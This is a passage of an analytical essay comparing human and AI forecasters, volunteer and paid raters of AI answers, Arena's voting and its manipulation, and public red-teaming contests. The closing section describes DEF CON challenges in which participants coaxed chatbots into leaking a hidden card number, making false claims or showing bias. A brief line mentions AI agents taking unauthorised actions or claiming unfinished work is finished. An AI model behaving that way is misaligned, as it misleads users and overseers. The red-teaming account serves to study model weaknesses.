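Bots also compete with ordinary members in the Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen took third. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held first place and five of the top ten by 20 August, with the summer Cup still running. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

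Results elsewhere are similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked several AI systems as statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The institute had to extrapolate because the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast* and pointed to the wide lead of Metaculus's professionals, which has since disappeared.

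### Why people might still take part

Some members presumably forecast to improve the public's information, but that reason is weaker now. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found in May that ordinary AI models with a simple prompt were already close to the community prediction, and specialised bots do even better. One more amateur forecast adds little when anyone can buy one of professional quality for a few dollars.

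A high rank is also weaker evidence of a person's own skill now, because top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, as De Neufville notes. Metaculus could create a humans-only leaderboard, but it would have trouble checking whether people had used a bot. Most of the prize money already goes to bots, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers their makers $175,000 a year.

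Interest in the questions doesn't depend on beating a machine, and so far people have kept entering. The Cup had 551 human entrants in summer 2025, 539 in autumn and 1,130 in spring 2026. The number who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions hardly changed, at 51, 42 and 54. In each of the three Cups, everyone who finished ahead of Metaculus's own best-placed bot came from this group, partly because a skipped question scores nothing. These figures are from before bots reached the top of the rankings, so we can't tell from them whether losing to software will drive the committed forecasters away.

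AI developers face a similar choice about how much reviewing to leave to AI. Metaculus could tell that bots had caught up because events settled the questions. A developer that compares AI reviewers with human ones on cases where nobody can establish the right answer will learn only how often they agree, and high agreement could mean that both make the same mistakes.

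## Quizz and Planet Hunters

Rating a chatbot's answer is more like labelling a picture than forecasting an election, because the rater judges each item once and usually doesn't learn whether the judgement was right. Two experiments compared volunteers with paid workers on this kind of task. Both experiments' organisers already knew the right answers to many of the items, so they could measure how well each group did.

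### Buying adverts instead of answers

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) describes a website of short multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. Some questions had known answers, which the site used to measure how much each user knew. The others had no confirmed answer, so the site inferred one from the replies of its more knowledgeable users.

Quizz did not pay its users, but Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich bought adverts through Google to recruit them. They reported to Google how much each person who clicked had contributed, so that its system could look for more people like the best contributors. For the medical quizzes, the system began placing the adverts on health sites such as Mayo Clinic and HealthLine. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. The adverts cost an average of 16 cents for each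 new answer at an estimated 99% accuracy, ranging from 2 cents for disease symptoms to 54 cents for matching artists to songs.

The site scored each user by the information in their answers. If a question has n options and a user picks the right one with probability q, each answer is worth

log₂ n + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(n − 1))

bits. Someone who guesses at random scores zero, and someone who is always right scores log₂ n. The user's total is this value multiplied by the number of answers. The table shows what it means for questions with four options.

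| Chance of a right answer | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed to match one from a perfect user |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0 | – |
| 50% | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1 |

By this measure, a user who is right 90% of the time is worth more than six users who are right half the time. Simply counting right answers would make that user worth less than two of them.

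A new user with nine right answers out of ten may have been lucky, so Quizz averaged the score over every value of q that could have produced the record, weighted by how likely each was. Nine out of ten then scores 1.14 bits per answer, and 90 out of 100 scores 1.34. When choosing what to ask next, the program also subtracted one standard deviation from the score. This gave little credit to users with few recorded answers and favored asking them another question with a known answer. The program also accounted for the chance that the user would leave, which was higher after a wrong answer.

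An advertising campaign aimed at one quiz's subject brought in 2,866 answers, while a campaign with the same budget that used keywords from all the quizzes and sent Google no feedback brought in 279. But each answer from the targeted campaign carried only about a fifth more information, so targeting mainly found people who were willing to keep answering.

### Who leaves and who stays

On Quizz, people who knew the subject kept answering, while those who didn't soon left. This can make a crowd's answers much more accurate even if no one learns anything. Suppose half of a site's users are right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If everyone answers 30 questions, 70% of the answers are right, but if the less accurate half leave after five, 84% are right.

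Paying people removed this effect. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich hired workers on Mechanical Turk at 5 cents a question and on the freelance site oDesk at $5 to $15 an hour, with a bonus on both sites for a high score. Most of these workers did little better than chance but carried on because they were paid. The best worker was right 68% of the time over 40 questions, which gave about as much information as 13 answers at 99% accuracy.

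The experiment's adverts reached people who were already reading about the subject, while the marketplaces offered the job to whoever wanted work. The two groups therefore differed in knowledge before they answered anything, so the experiment does not show that pay made anyone's answers worse. Offering money to a random half of the people who clicked on the adverts would have been a cleaner test.

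Volunteer projects commonly end up relying on a small core. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a site where volunteers help researchers classify data. On average, the most active 10% did 79% of the work in a project's first 180 days. About 73% of the volunteers never came back after their first day, and the rest made 85% of the classifications. But they measured how much people did and how fast, so their data cannot show whether the volunteers who stayed were also more accurate.

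AI raters who depend on the income are unlikely to leave just because they find the judgements hard. So their employer has to identify the weaker raters, using questions with known answers, and then retrain them or move them to subjects they know better.

### Showing answers and showing ranks

Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also varied what users saw as they played. The table gives the approximate effect of each feature. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

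| What the user saw | All answers | Correct answers | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +14% | +14% | +20% |
| Only whether their answer was right | – | – | +2% |
| Their number of correct answers | +9% | +9% | −2% |
| Their information score | +9% | +6% | +4% |
| How many other users got the question right | +3% | +4% | +10% |
| Their rank by percentage correct | −7% | −10% | −5% |
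| Their rank by number correct | – | – | −2% |

Showing people the right answer helped much more than only telling them whether they were right or wrong, which suggests that they wanted to learn about the subject as well as test themselves. It increased the number of correct answers mainly by getting people to answer more questions, so feedback may do more to keep people participating than to teach them. That would fit the Good Judgment Project's finding that experienced forecasters were no better calibrated than newcomers.

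When users saw a running count of their correct answers, they answered more questions, but the total information fell slightly, apparently because the count encouraged weak users to stay too. Showing the information score instead avoided this problem.

The rankings were either harmful or had no effect, although they had strongly increased participation when the site was new. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suspected that the top places had since become too hard to reach. In a small follow-up test, a ranking based only on the past week led to more participation than the all-time ranking. The Metaculus Cup gives newcomers a similar chance by starting a new ranking each season.

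These percentages are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests came from a Poisson regression, which tends to overstate certainty when a few people answer far more questions than everyone else, as they did on Quizz. The large effects are more believable than those of 2% or 3%.

AI raters who work only on open cases could at least get a few items with known answers, and see the right answer and an explanation after each one.

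### Light curves and three ways to pay

Planet Hunters is a Zooniverse project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, which causes a dip in the star's light curve, a graph of its brightness over time. To a distant observer, Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1% and the Earth by 0.01%, so the dips from small planets are hard to distinguish from noise. The project's astronomers added simulated dips to some of the real curves, which gave them items with known answers.

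In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues took 1,000 curves that volunteers had already marked, 250 with simulated dips and 750 that seemed to have none. They gave these curves to 356 workers on Mechanical Turk, randomly assigned to earn 8 cents a minute, 3.31 cents a curve or 1.97 cents for each dip they marked. No one's pay depended on accuracy. In a pilot, some workers paid per mark had made over $30 an hour, so the researchers adjusted the rates, and average earnings in all three groups came to between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour.

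Precision is the share of a group's marks that hit a simulated dip, and recall is the share of the simulated dips that the group found. The third column is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

| | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean | Marks per curve | Seconds per curve | Pay per curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 0.58 | 1.25 | – | 0 |
| Paid by time | 0.713 | 0.497 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 35 | 4.6 cents |
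| Paid per curve | 0.660 | 0.454 | 0.54 | 1.38 | 21 | 3.3 cents |
| Paid per mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 28 | 3.7 cents |

Workers paid by time were the most precise and found nearly as many dips as the volunteers. Those paid per curve worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per mark made about 50% more marks than the volunteers, and more of their marks were wrong. They may not have been cheating. Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that someone paid this way might honestly "see" more dips in an ambiguous curve. A red-teamer who earns a bounty for each failure has the same incentive to count a borderline output as a failure.

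The gap between volunteers and paid workers depended on how deep the dips were compared with the noise. On the easiest curves, volunteers were less precise than workers paid by time or per curve. On the hardest curves, volunteers were more precise than workers paid per curve or per mark. Volunteers and workers paid per mark also found the most dips in these curves, while workers paid per curve found by far the fewest. If a developer lets software handle the easy cases and sends the rest to people, its raters will mostly see hard items, the kind on which paying per item did worst.

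The comparison among the three pay schemes is strong because Mao and colleagues assigned them at random. It is harder to compare paid workers with volunteers, who used a different interface with a different tutorial and extra questions. Some volunteers were also keen amateur astronomers with a lot of practice, while each paid worker could take part only once, for at most an hour or 200 curves. The researchers also left out curves that had seemed particularly confusing in the volunteers' results, which may have made the volunteers look better.

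Many of the paid workers said they stopped because they weren't sure they were doing a good job. Some worried about the requester, and others about their own record, since a rejected task on Mechanical Turk earns nothing and lowers the worker's approval rating. So paid workers may also drop out when they doubt themselves, at least when bad work can hurt their pay or rating. But self-doubt is a poor guide to skill, so a careful worker may leave before an overconfident one.

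### Unpaid, or better informed?

Volunteers often know more about the subject than the paid workers they are compared with. Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020), in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, tried to separate the effects of knowledge and pay. They asked people whether web pages listed meetings of Alcoholics Anonymous. Unpaid members of an online recovery community were right 72% of the time. Paid workers who said they belonged to a similar fellowship and passed a three-question screening were right 61% of the time, and unscreened paid workers were right 56% of the time.

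That leaves a gap of about 12 points between paid and unpaid people who supposedly had the same background, though some of the screened workers may have lied to get the job. The volunteers also admitted doubt more often. They chose "not sure" for 9.5% of the pages, compared with 2.1% for unscreened workers, and Rubya and colleagues excluded those answers when calculating accuracy. On an easier task, finding meetings that software had missed, all three groups scored between 80% and 82%.

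Rubya and colleagues spent two months and $6,000 on advertising to recruit the volunteers. That came to $13.33 per volunteer, compared with about $3 for each paid worker.

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent comparison on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, the researchers recruited 115 paid workers and checked their edits and those of ordinary visitors by hand. Visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers' for data that was hard to find and 1.5 times as accurate for data that required expertise. Visitors who took an accompanying survey rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, against 2.4 to 2.9 for the paid workers.

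However, the two groups had different tasks. The paid workers had to add a professor missing from the list, which meant finding six pieces of information, while visitors could correct whatever they happened to know. This freedom probably explains part of the visitors' lead.

Much of the volunteers' advantage in these studies probably came from the knowledge and interest that brought them to the task. An AI developer can pay for knowledge, as Mercor's clients do when they have lawyers grade legal briefs. It could also let raters choose their subjects and give them a "not sure" button that doesn't reduce their pay.

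### Telling people what the work is for

Interest in a task is hard to assign at random, but an organiser can change what people believe about the task's purpose. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells, told a second only to mark "objects of interest", and warned a third that nobody would keep their work.

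| | Told about tumours | Given no reason | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

A good cause got people to do more, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Knowing that the work would be thrown away made people about 7 percentage points less accurate after adjustment for country. Chandler and Kapelner note that people have no incentive to be careful when nobody will check their work, so the drop may not have happened because the work felt pointless. In a survey afterwards, this group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the group given no reason did, although people who had quit early never took the survey.

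The pattern was reversed with volunteers. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, invited 3,300 Zooniverse members to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland, and 197 took part. A third of the invitations included a sentence about how the work would advance crowd science and machine learning, another third included one about how it would save the researchers from hiring student assistants, and the rest included neither.

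People who read either appeal classified fewer images, but more accurately. They answered all the questions about an image correctly 49% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, compared with 35% without an appeal. Only the difference between 49% and 35% was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The number of accurate classifications was about the same in all three groups.

Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the appeals made the same people more careful or attracted different people, because they couldn't observe those who declined. Both experiments suggest that telling people the purpose of their work changes how they divide their effort between speed and care, and that an organiser can't predict which they will favour. An AI developer that tells its raters how it uses their ratings should measure their accuracy as well as their output, because output could rise while accuracy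 falls.

### When better pay buys better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported that Mechanical Turk workers did more work when they were paid more, but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. But workers who had to finish a whole batch before getting paid did better work, for less money, than those paid for each item.

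Wallace and colleagues also found no benefit from higher pay. Workers paid $8 an hour were accurate in 79% of their edits, those paid $12 in 76% and those paid $16 in 73%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Bonuses for quality also had mixed results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort, although people worked better when the bonus rose from one task to the next. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), social incentives had no measurable effect, and two financial schemes did best. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other, Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each raised the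 average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost 0.5.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues explain much of this disagreement. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 typos. A randomly chosen third could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Under ordinary Mechanical Turk conditions, these workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers without a bonus. An unconditional extra dollar brought the same improvement, but the average payment was $1.50, compared with $0.97 with the conditional bonus.

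The bonus had to be large enough to notice. In a second experiment, a 5-cent bonus did little, and workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar. Shaw's team had offered only a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents in base pay. In the other study, every bonus was at least four times the base pay, so even the smallest may already have gotten workers to put in most of the effort they could.

The threat of losing pay also mattered. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Ho and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk workers treat all pay as partly dependent on quality because they expect requesters to reject bad work. Higher pay may have improved proofreading because it gave workers more to lose.

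Bonuses also worked when people had to spot differences between pictures. They had no significant overall effect on transcribing handwriting or accented speech, even though the workers transcribing speech got only about 75% of the words right and had plenty of room to improve. People who took longer did better on the two tasks where bonuses worked, but not on the two transcription tasks. A bonus can get people to spend more time on a task, which helps if they need to reread a page but not if they can't understand an unfamiliar accent.

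Checking whether an AI system's long report matches its sources is probably like proofreading, because a second look will often find more errors. Another minute may not do much to improve a rater's judgment of which of two poems is better. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap test: give a small group a flat fee and see whether those who take longer are more accurate. For AI rating, that test needs items with known answers. Their bonus didn't need known answers because it compared workers with one another, but it would also pay nothing extra to the only rater who notices an error.

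## OpenAssistant and Arena

Two large groups of volunteers have rated chatbots' answers without an answer key. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and ranked conversations in 2023 to train a free chatbot. Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, compare answers from two anonymous models. By June 2026 they had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena.

### Volunteers train a chatbot

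OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Its organisers needed examples of good replies and rankings of which replies people preferred. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts people's preferences, and then trained the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scored highly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The first release, in April 2023, contained 161,443 messages, nearly all written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

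The website split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening question, another answered it in the role of the assistant, and others labelled the messages or ranked competing replies. Nobody had to finish a conversation, so the project lost little when someone left.

Under the published settings, each set of replies needed three rankings. The organisers merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the most widely shared preferences first and skips any later one that would contradict them. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged ranking is A, B, C, because all three put A and B above C and two put A above B. Each person's ranking counts equally, whatever their record.

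Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for the laborious ones, and could follow daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" of the users who drew the most complaints. People who wrote replies earned extra points if others later ranked those replies highly, and could lose points if others marked them as spam. Kilcher and colleagues describe no similar penalty for ranking other people's replies carelessly.

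So many OpenAssistant volunteers wanted to write opening questions that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones would get replies. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single question still waiting to be drawn. Organisers who rely on volunteers' interest alone may get too much of the popular work and too little of the rest.

In a survey of 270 people from the project's Discord channel, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive, but 96% were glad they had contributed. This suggests that many cared more about the project's purpose than about the tasks. The survey probably overstates volunteers' satisfaction, though, because people who had lost interest were less likely to see it.

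### Did the raters agree?

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) asked 24 people with master's degrees to choose between pairs of OpenAssistant replies, using guidelines adapted from the original ones. Their choices matched the volunteers' rankings only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices should have been easy, because the researchers had picked the two replies the volunteers had ranked furthest apart.

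The lab raters agreed with one another more often. Each had to judge 30 pairs, which makes 720 choices across 326 pairs, so at most 197 pairs can have had three raters. All three raters chose the same reply in 107 pairs, which is at least 54% of the pairs with three raters, compared with 25% expected by chance. But these unanimous choices matched the volunteers' rankings only 59% of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

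The mismatch therefore can't come only from random differences in taste among the lab raters. The volunteers may have ranked carelessly, or the two groups may have wanted different things from a reply. Without a right answer to check against, we can't tell from the comparison which group judged better.

Raters of other AI answers also disagree a lot. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.27 in one dataset and 0.39 in another. If both options are equally popular, 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.16. The comparison is rough because those two datasets used graded scales.

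It is also unclear how much the rankings helped the chatbot. Kilcher and colleagues trained one version of a model on written replies alone and another using the reward model as well. The second version did better when other language models judged it, with a rating of 1,068 against 979, but worse on a programming test, with a score of 0.15 against 0.20. They suspect part of the problem was that volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas the reward model had to score replies written by a chatbot.

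### Why OpenAssistant stopped

On 24 October 2023, OpenAssistant's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced that the project was closing. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team considered the project a success because other developers had trained models on its data, but could no longer justify the work of running and moderating the website.

By then, contributions had slowed. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 208,584 messages up to 5 November, and the April release already had about three quarters as many. Volunteers had added more than 50,000 messages a month in the first three months and about 7,000 a month after that. The project paid no wages, but it still needed servers and moderators when fewer people were contributing.

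### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a question and two models answer side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or say both are bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, presented this as a way to collect fresh questions that reflect how people use chatbots.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If model A has rating R₁ and model B has rating R₂, the chance that a voter who picks a winner will choose A is

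1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

If A is rated 1,500 and B 1,400, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 20-point lead gives only 53%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. The program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. OpenAssistant's reward model used essentially the same formula, but scored individual replies rather than whole models.

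Small differences in rank often mean little, so Arena also publishes the range of ranks that a model could plausibly have. Arena calculates the best rank in this range as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own.

### Why people vote for free

Arena's visitors can use chatbots for free, including some that developers haven't released yet. Arena's *FAQ* tells them that their votes shape the rankings and influence which unreleased models go forward. Some may also vote because they're curious which models they talked to. Willison noted that Copilot Arena, a related tool for programmers, explicitly gave users free access to models in return for their votes and usage data.

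Arena had counted 700 million conversations by June 2026, with about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Not every mode on the site lets people vote, but the ratio suggests that most visitors come mainly to use the chatbots. If so, judging between two answers takes them little extra effort. OpenAssistant's volunteers had to do more work, because they ranked replies to other people's questions and looked up facts.

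Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also studied personal markets on Manifold, analysed Arena's public vote log in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They counted about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 internet addresses between May 2023 and August 2024, or fewer than four votes per address on average. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes they analysed in detail. A small number of heavy users also supplied a large part of OpenAssistant's data.

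### What a vote measures

According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, the founding paper reported that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' ratings. This is better evidence than agreement among visitors alone, but comparing the two groups can't reveal mistakes they share.

Voters have one advantage over most raters: they asked the question and know what they wanted. But they may not know whether the answer is true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes reward answers for seeming helpful much more than for being correct, honest or safe. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar medicine could easily prefer a clear, confident answer that gives the wrong dose.

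Voters can also favour an answer for its length or layout. Arena's "style control" adds such features to the rating formula. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes for that reason alone. Without style control, that model would be rated about 70 points higher. With enough votes on answers of different lengths, Arena can attribute those 70 points to length and rate the models equally.

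Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, so correcting for length can penalise useful detail. OpenAssistant instead told its volunteers to ignore length and put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, which avoids this problem as long as they follow the instructions.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, and found that voters became harder to please. On average, 17% of votes called both answers bad, and for any given pair that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

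The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend also appeared on easy English questions and during periods when the website didn't change. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's standards. But the voters may also have become better at noticing flaws, which would make their later verdicts more accurate. The voting data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

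A developer that counts how often its reviewers reject an AI system's answers could mistake a change in its reviewers for a change in the system, as users do when they complain that an unchanged chatbot has got worse. The developer could repeat a set of old answers in each month's work and subtract any change in their rejection rate. Unlike known-answer items, these repeated answers don't require anyone to know which answers are right. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction on 18 models, estimating the trend for each from votes on the others. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

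### Manipulation and private tests

Hiding the models' names protects the rankings only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* cites several studies that found sites of this kind open to manipulation. It may not take many votes to change the top of the table. In a 2026 study by Huang and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, removing a handful of preferences could change which model came first.

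An organiser can at least discard votes cast too quickly. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small site that ran for four days and counted votes only from people who had enough time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. In a second round, voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but not careful readers with poor judgement or people who deliberately favour one model.

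Developers can also gain an advantage without breaking any rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and others, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. It also found that Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The developers of closed models therefore received more data, which could help them tune their models to Arena's voters.

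Publishing only the best result can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. That adds only about two percentage points to the model's expected win rate against an equally good opponent, but it can change the order of closely ranked models. Using only votes cast after release would remove this error, but not any advantage from tuning the model to voters' tastes.

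Showing some models more often than others can also make the ratings inaccurate. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry ratings could be accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons.

Arena defends private testing in its FAQ, saying that companies already try many versions privately and that testing them on Arena gives the public a say in which ones go forward. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* adds that the leaderboard lists only generally available models, and that anyone can check the rankings with its published code and partial data. These are reasonable safeguards against calculation errors, but they don't answer the complaint about choosing the best result, because outsiders would need to know how many versions each company had tested and how the others scored.

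*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that leaderboards like Arena's seem to measure how persuasive answers are. That may be true, but unequal access for developers is weak evidence for it. A more direct test would have people vote on answers whose accuracy was known and count how often they preferred a convincing false one.

### From a volunteer site to a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started selling evaluations in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's customers include AI developers that it also ranks, which gives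 it a reason to keep them happy. However, its rankings would be worth little to those developers if the public stopped trusting Arena.

Arena also relies less on new votes than it used to. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which rates models before enough people have voted on them. Arena's *Product Changelog* says AutoEval uses reward models based on millions of users' preferences. This saves time, but the reward models may also learn the voters' weaknesses. If voters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward models will probably favour them too.

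Other new measures depend on what a model does. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims that unfinished work is finished. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score based on how often an AI agent's commands fail. A failed command leaves a record that anyone can check, so it is stronger evidence than a preference vote. In November, Arena reorganised its agent rankings into six such indexes, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

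### How the two pools differ from forecasting crowds

Forecasters get a score once the outcome is known, but Arena's voters learn only which model they preferred. Someone who chose an answer with a false claim may discover the error later, but the vote still counts. OpenAssistant's writers could see how others received their replies, so they learned what was popular rather than what was correct.

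OpenAssistant and Arena also let poor judges keep their influence. By contrast, poor forecasters lose mana on Manifold, and the Good Judgment Project gave their forecasts less weight. Many weak users of Quizz left on their own, but Arena's voters get no signal that might lead them to do the same. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete a troll's messages, and the organisers banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's replies, but neither measure reduced the weight of honest people who ranked replies badly.

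Random mistakes do limited damage in a large pool. If a fifth of Arena's voters chose by coin flip, a model that would otherwise win 64% of its matchups would win 61%. Its 100-point lead would shrink to 79 points, but the order would stay the same. Shared mistakes are more serious, because adding more voters with the same bias makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

The third difference is that the make-up of the pool matters more when people rate answers by preference, because their own tastes become the standard. A forecasting crowd doesn't have to resemble the public, since a treaty passes or fails regardless of who forecasts it.

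In OpenAssistant's survey, 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women prefer reply A to reply B. A pool that is 89% male will prefer A by 57% to 43%, but a population that is half women will prefer B by 55% to 45%. Getting more volunteers from the same places wouldn't correct this.

The languages were even less representative. OpenAssistant's final release has 1,405 messages in Esperanto, 1,274 in Arabic and 14 in Hindi. A volunteer pool depends heavily on who hears about the project, and Spanish reached 47,513 messages partly because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised it.

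Arena describes its voters as a diverse global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but that doesn't show how closely they match the people who use the models. Its public log records the language of each question but not the voter's age, sex or occupation, so outsiders can't reweight the votes to match a wider population. A developer that recruits its own raters can ask for these details and compare the groups' preferences before averaging them. It should still check factual answers directly, since even a representative crowd can be wrong about the dose of a medicine.

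## Public red-teaming contests

In public red-teaming contests, people try to make AI models fail in order to earn points, a place on a leaderboard or a chance at a prize. Job boards advertise similar work at $90 an hour, but most contestants earn nothing. Unlike voters on the chatbot site Arena, contestants usually find out whether they succeeded, because the organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure.

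### DEF CON, August 2023

An early large contest took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. If nobody came back for a second session, participants did about 1,870 hours of testing in total, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

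The participants brought far more variety than one employee would have. The organisers recruited beyond the usual hackers, and Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 220 community college students took part. The leader of an arts nonprofit in Tulsa came to see what chatbots would teach students about Oklahoma's racist laws. An 11-year-old also took part and told CyberScoop he was proud of having broken "probably seven AI".

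Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or do a sum wrong. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation to human graders. Getting a model to make a false claim earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group earned 50, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

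Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions (42%), or about 1.2 accepted failures per participant. (The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.) Some decisions were hard. For example, one participant got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this broke the rule against ranking groups of people.

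AI Village, one of the organisers, had expected this. At a trial run at Howard University, it needed about one grader for every five players. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* concludes that final grades need more than one grader, partly because some submissions depend on cultural knowledge that a single grader may lack.

According to the recap, a board of challenges let beginners and experts choose their own level of difficulty. But players could also keep trying in one conversation until an attempt worked, and conversations averaged about ten turns. AI Village advises other organisers to limit turns in the easier challenges so that players have to try more ideas.

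The main finding was that the chatbots were rather hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to push into saying false things, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. This finding is about chatbots in general. The published data did not name the developer behind each answer, and some developers had entered research models with little safety training while others had added extra safeguards, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

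### Gray Swan's contests

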